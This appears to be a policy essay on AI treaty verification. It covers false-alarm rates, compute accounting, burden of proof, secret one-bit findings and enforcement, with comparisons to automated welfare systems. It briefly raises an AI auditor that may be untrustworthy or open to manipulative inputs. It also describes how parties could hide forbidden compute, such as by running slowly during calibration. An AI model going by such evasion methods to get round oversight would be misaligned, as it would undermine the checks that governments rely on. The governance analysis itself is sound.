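As of October 2026, nobody appears to be operating an AI treaty inspector, although some of the parts exist. Nvidia's H100 chip has Confidential Computing, which the UK AI Security Institute has used in a pilot of confidential safety tests with the AI developer Anthropic. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could hack current versions of the technology. Microsoft and Huawei let governments examine sensitive source code under tight physical controls.

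Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff need no new technology. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought checks run by AI were one to four years away. They warned that a model capable enough for the work might not be trustworthy, and that it would need better defences against inputs written to manipulate it. Harack and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. AI models have improved a great deal since then, which makes a competent AI auditor more likely but does much less to make rival governments trust one.

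### Most reports could be wrong

Suppose an inspector makes a large number of checks. Let p be the share of checks in which there is a real violation, d the share of violations it detects, and f its false-alarm rate. Then

wrong-report share = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + dp].

If an AI inspector makes 10,000 checks and 10 of them involve real violations, a 90 per cent detection rate means it reports 9 of the violations. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it also reports about 100 of the 9,990 compliant cases. About 92 per cent of its reports are wrong, although it gives the right answer in 99 per cent of checks.

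| False-alarm rate | False reports | True reports | Wrong-report share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 9 | 92% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 9 | 10% |

These rates are invented, since nobody can measure them for a system that doesn't exist. The share of reports that are wrong depends heavily on how common violations are. If 1,000 of the 10,000 checks involved a violation, only 9 per cent of reports would be wrong. But a treaty is supposed to make violations rare, and if deterrence cut them from 10 to one, 99 per cent of the same inspector's reports would be wrong.

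It would also be hard to prove that an inspector had achieved the 0.01 per cent error rate in the bottom row. The inspector would have to pass about 30,000 tests without a mistake, compared with 300 for a rate of 1 per cent, and both sides would have to know that the work in every test was compliant.

Combining several kinds of evidence could help a great deal, depending on how negotiators combined them. Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification. Three use technology: security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. Suppose, unrealistically, that each layer had a 90 per cent detection rate and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, and that their errors were unrelated.

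| What counts as a report | Violations reported, of 10 | False reports | Wrong-report share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one layer raises an alarm | 10 | 585 | 98% |
| At least two layers agree | 10 | 15 | 59% |
| At least three layers agree | 10 | 0.2 | 2% |

A government that treated every alarm as a report would get more false reports as it added layers. Waiting for three alarms would nearly solve this, but only if the layers' errors were unrelated. Two layers that shared a mistaken assumption would raise the same false alarm together and appear to confirm each other. Detection is also likely to be worse than the table implies because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a state planning a violation would choose the route on which it was least likely to be caught.

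### When the computing time does not add up

The proposals rely on checks such as compute accounting, which compares the computing a party could have done with the computing it has declared. If the chips were busy for much longer than the declared work required, the party may have used the extra time for something forbidden.

The inspector can count the hours for which the chips were running. To work out how many of those hours the declared work explains, it needs to know how efficiently the chips ran, because they never reach their theoretical top speed. In one of RAND's versions,

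chip-hours explained = declared operations / (top speed per hour × assumed efficiency).

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 2,000 hours, about twelve weeks, entirely on declared work. That is 20 million chip-hours. The chips run at 35 per cent of their top speed, but the inspector assumes 50 per cent, which according to Baker and colleagues is a common figure for training a model. On that assumption, the declared work accounts for only 14 million chip-hours. The missing 6 million equal 3,000 chips running for the whole twelve weeks, enough to count as a large AI project, even though the developer has done nothing wrong.

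The assumed efficiency plays the same role here as dividing by 26 did in Robodebt, but the inspector has a better reason for its assumption than Centrelink had. If it assumed 35 per cent and the developer secretly reached 50 per cent, the developer could hide 6 million chip-hours of forbidden work. An inspector worried about cheating will therefore assume a high efficiency, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that honest parties might then be unable to account for their computing. They suggest assuming the best efficiency achievable in practice instead of a large overestimate, and giving the inspected party technical help to reach it. This help would give know-how to a competitor.

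An honest party can also have good reasons for running slowly. For example, a company may give up some efficiency to answer its users quickly. Measuring electricity instead of time doesn't solve this problem, because the energy needed for each operation depends on the type of work, the temperature and the speed of the chip.

Similar failures could arise if an inspector reran a sample of the declared work and compared the results, because two computers can disagree even when nobody has cheated. Suppose a chip stores numbers only from −128 to 127 and replaces anything larger with 127. If it adds 127 and 50 and then subtracts 50, it gets 77. If it combines the 50 and the −50 first, it gets 127. Baker and colleagues think engineers could remove each source of disagreement they identified in running a finished model. For training, some experiments suggest that the random variation is small compared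 with the signs of cheating.

An AI auditor might also judge whether training data look normal. Baker and colleagues caution that language, region and innovation can make legitimate data look unusual. An auditor trained mainly on English text might flag one country's developers more often than another's, which would be hard to defend after the Dutch risk model.

A treaty's purpose can also differ from what a machine can measure. A limit on the number of operations used in training is easy to state, but Baker and colleagues note that it may not capture the aim of preventing harmful capabilities. In that case, even a perfect inspector would enforce a poor rule. Treaty drafters would also have to settle questions like the one that divided the programmers who encoded a speed limit, such as whether a training run that stops and later resumes counts once or twice.

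### Proving that nothing happened

A state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but to show that it lacks one, or that no secret team is working on one, it would have to rule out every place where the capability or the team might be. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. They say inspectors cope with it by starting from what the state has declared, looking separately for omissions, and tracking something that exists in limited quantities. Chips suit the last method because the more of them the declared work accounts for, the fewer are left for secret work.

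Some computing hardware will always go unchecked. Harack and colleagues imagine a flawless system that covers 80 per cent of a state's hardware, and ask how worried its rivals should be about the other 20 per cent. They think the answer depends on the politics of the agreement. But if a treaty doesn't settle that question, it also doesn't settle who loses when nobody can tell what the 20 per cent was doing. Australian law required Centrelink to prove that a welfare recipient owed a debt, but the agency's procedure made recipients prove that they didn't.

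Baker and colleagues say that an inspector could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, and cite nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent. This is easier to justify than treating an unanswered letter as fraud, because foreign inspectors cannot enter a data centre unless the host lets them in, whereas Australian officials could legally require an employer to produce payroll records. If refusing had no consequences, every violator would refuse. A government can also be expected to receive an inspector's request, while a letter may never reach the person it is addressed to.

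But innocent governments have reasons to refuse too. Harack and colleagues recount that Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq because he feared that foreign powers would use what the inspections revealed about his security services to attack his regime. After the 2003 invasion, searchers found no stockpiles of banned weapons. An AI inspector would need access to some of a state's most valuable secrets, so innocent governments could refuse fairly often.

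Baker and colleagues also mention the milder option of defining the refusal itself as a procedural violation. This seems better because the treaty could set a separate penalty for refusing access, and governments would not have to claim that the party had trained a forbidden model. Michigan could likewise have distinguished overpayments from fraud.

A party that cooperates but cannot produce the evidence also needs separate treatment. To protect users' privacy, Baker and colleagues suggest that developers might store the data needed for some checks for only a few days, especially if the inspector finds no discrepancy. If the inspector raised a question a year later, an honest developer would be in the same position as the Australians who no longer had their payslips. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data costs roughly 0.01 per cent as much as processing it, so cost is not the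 obstacle. A treaty could bar inspectors from drawing any conclusion from the absence of records that the rules allowed a party to delete.

Their suggestions for deciding whom to blame contain another presumption. A cloud company, which rents out computers, would have to report violations by its customers. Failure to report one could count as a sign that the company was complicit, even if it had not noticed the violation.

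### A yes or no without reasons

A one-bit answer, such as yes or no, reveals little about the inspected party. Even 10,000 such answers add up to only 1,250 bytes, while a large model's weights can take up terabytes. But a party that wrongly receives a "no", with no explanation, cannot find the mistake behind it. If Arkansas's program had returned only "no" for Ethel Jacobs, the missing diabetes code would have stayed hidden.

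The inspected party may not know what the tests are. Baker and colleagues allow the inspector to keep them secret, because a party that could read them might find ways to pass while still breaking the rule. The party could insist that the tests reveal very little about its data, but this would only protect its secrets, not tell it why it had failed.

Some of this secrecy seems unnecessary. The one-bit limit protects the inspected party's secrets from the inspector, so it gives no reason to withhold the details from the inspected party. The system could send the yes or no to both sides and the full working only to the party whose data it had examined. The inspector could reasonably object if the details would reveal secret test questions, but that objection would not apply to compute accounting, where the working consists of chip counts, declared operations and an assumed efficiency. A developer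 that saw the assumed efficiency of 50 per cent would know to dispute that figure.

The inspector may need more than one bit as well. Baker and colleagues describe intermediate options, such as letting the inspector learn which part of a declaration deserves a closer look, but warn that even a few kilobytes could leak an algorithm. If each of the 109 reports in the first example came with 200 characters of explanation, the total would be about 22 kilobytes. A treaty could limit this disclosure by releasing explanations only for disputed findings.

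The human assessors that Harack and colleagues propose might decide such disputes, if they could consider new evidence and had the power to clear the party. Harack and colleagues doubt that people can find anything in a huge training dataset that software tools have missed, but think people could make sense of smaller items, such as a plan for how a model will be used.

Erasing an AI auditor's memory protects the secrets it has seen but also destroys the record of how it reached its finding. The two sides could instead seal the auditor, its inputs and its working notes inside the jointly guarded facility, and open them only for an appeal. A second auditor from a different developer could then examine the same material, and would be less likely to share the first one's mistakes.

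### What to do with a doubtful report

Baker and colleagues set out a series of responses to ambiguous findings. The inspector first asks for an explanation. It can then investigate the suspicious site or team more closely, demand more intrusive access, and in extreme cases ask the party to switch off some or all of its chips. Governments could also impose a partial penalty, or impose a penalty with some probability.

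The early steps resemble Centrelink's procedure before Robodebt, and would probably clear up many false reports with little effort. But a closer investigation helps only if it uses a different kind of evidence. RAND suggests, among other things, more random sampling in the suspect area. This would reduce chance errors, but an inspector that assumed the wrong efficiency would find the same missing chip-hours however often it sampled.

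The later steps are harder to justify. A pause would stop an ongoing violation in the known data centres, but Baker and colleagues reserve it for emergencies because it could be very expensive. HMRC's experience suggests that an agency can start using such a step routinely once it is available. Partial penalties are meant to deter a state from many small violations, each too ambiguous to punish. But an honest state that runs its chips in an unusual way would produce the same repeated, ambiguous findings, and would be penalised repeatedly for the inspector's error.

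Some proposed hardware would impose consequences automatically. Under a scheme called offline licensing, chips would send in records of their work and lose some of their functions if no confirmation came back in time. Harack and colleagues mention a similar idea for data centres in shipping containers, which might automatically require reinspection after losing contact for a set number of seconds. A broken cable could then have the same effect as a violation. Reinspection is a mild consequence, but disabled chips could cost an honest company a great deal. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

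Research on arms control also recommends a permanent consultative commission, in which experts from each side deal promptly with ambiguities and technical breaches. In compute accounting, the developer's engineers could explain to such a commission why their chips ran at 35 per cent. The commission would work less well when neither side was free to discuss the evidence, so its members would need some access to the sealed material. A commission of only the two rivals could also deadlock, and the treaty would have to specify whether the finding then stood or lapsed.

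Joint calibration would deal with the efficiency problem more directly. Both sides would run the same work on the same chips and measure how long it took, much as the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's explosions in 1988. Baker and colleagues suggest related methods, including comparing new chips with known ones and running declared work on similar hardware that both sides trust.

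One weakness in the comparison with 1988 is that a developer could deliberately run slowly during the calibration. The inspector would then assume a low efficiency and leave the developer spare hours for secret work. To prevent this, the two sides would have to write the test program together or let the inspector's engineers tune it. They would also have to repeat the calibration whenever the chips or methods changed, which happens often in AI.

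A treaty could also limit the AI system to advising, so that its report would start an inquiry but not establish a violation by itself. This would remove much of the harm from a high share of wrong reports, but only if the officials who decided could obtain their own evidence. If all they had was a "no" from a sealed machine, they would have to accept it or ignore it, and political pressure would probably decide which. The delay for an inquiry would usually be acceptable. Baker and colleagues note that the most advanced AI projects tend to take several months, so a week of questions would rarely let a violation finish unnoticed.

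### States are not benefit claimants

Treaty members would start from a much stronger position than Carla or Seema Misra. They would negotiate the rules, read much of the code beforehand and employ scientists who could redo the calculation. A state that thought the inspector unfair could threaten to leave. Harack and colleagues also point out that each state would often be both inspector and inspected. A government that insisted on a harsh assumption about efficiency would then be judged by it too, whereas Centrelink's officials never had to pass their own income test.

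States are also more dangerous opponents than people on benefits. A government might spend billions to defeat an inspector, but few claimants would redesign their working lives to defeat a data-matching program. Treaty inspectors can therefore justify more secrecy about their tests, and more suspicion of refusals, than a benefits agency could.

The main argument for tolerating false alarms is that a missed violation could be disastrous. Harack and colleagues think governments may regard secret cheating on an important AI agreement as an unacceptable danger. In the first example, only 9 of about 109 reports are true, so a government that imposed sanctions after every report would impose about 11 wrongful sanctions for each justified one. That makes sense only if an unpunished violation does more than roughly 11 times as much harm as a wrongful sanction. Someone who fears that a secret model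 could help terrorists build a biological weapon might accept that ratio.

But some of the proposed penalties would be disastrous too. The enforcement options that Baker and colleagues list include withdrawing security guarantees and launching cyber or physical attacks. They hope these measures would deter violations and so never be used. Such threats deter only governments that believe they can avoid the penalty by complying, and that belief would weaken if a large share of the inspector's reports were wrong. By contrast, asking for an explanation is such a minor step that it is worth taking even if 99 reports in 100 are wrong.

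Smaller states and companies would have fewer of these advantages. Among other ways to get countries to take part, RAND suggests using export controls to keep chips concentrated in cooperative states, which would leave a country that depended on imported chips little room to object to a finding. A company would not be a party to the treaty. Its government might accept a doubtful finding against the company to preserve the agreement, and the company would then need a way to contest that finding at home.
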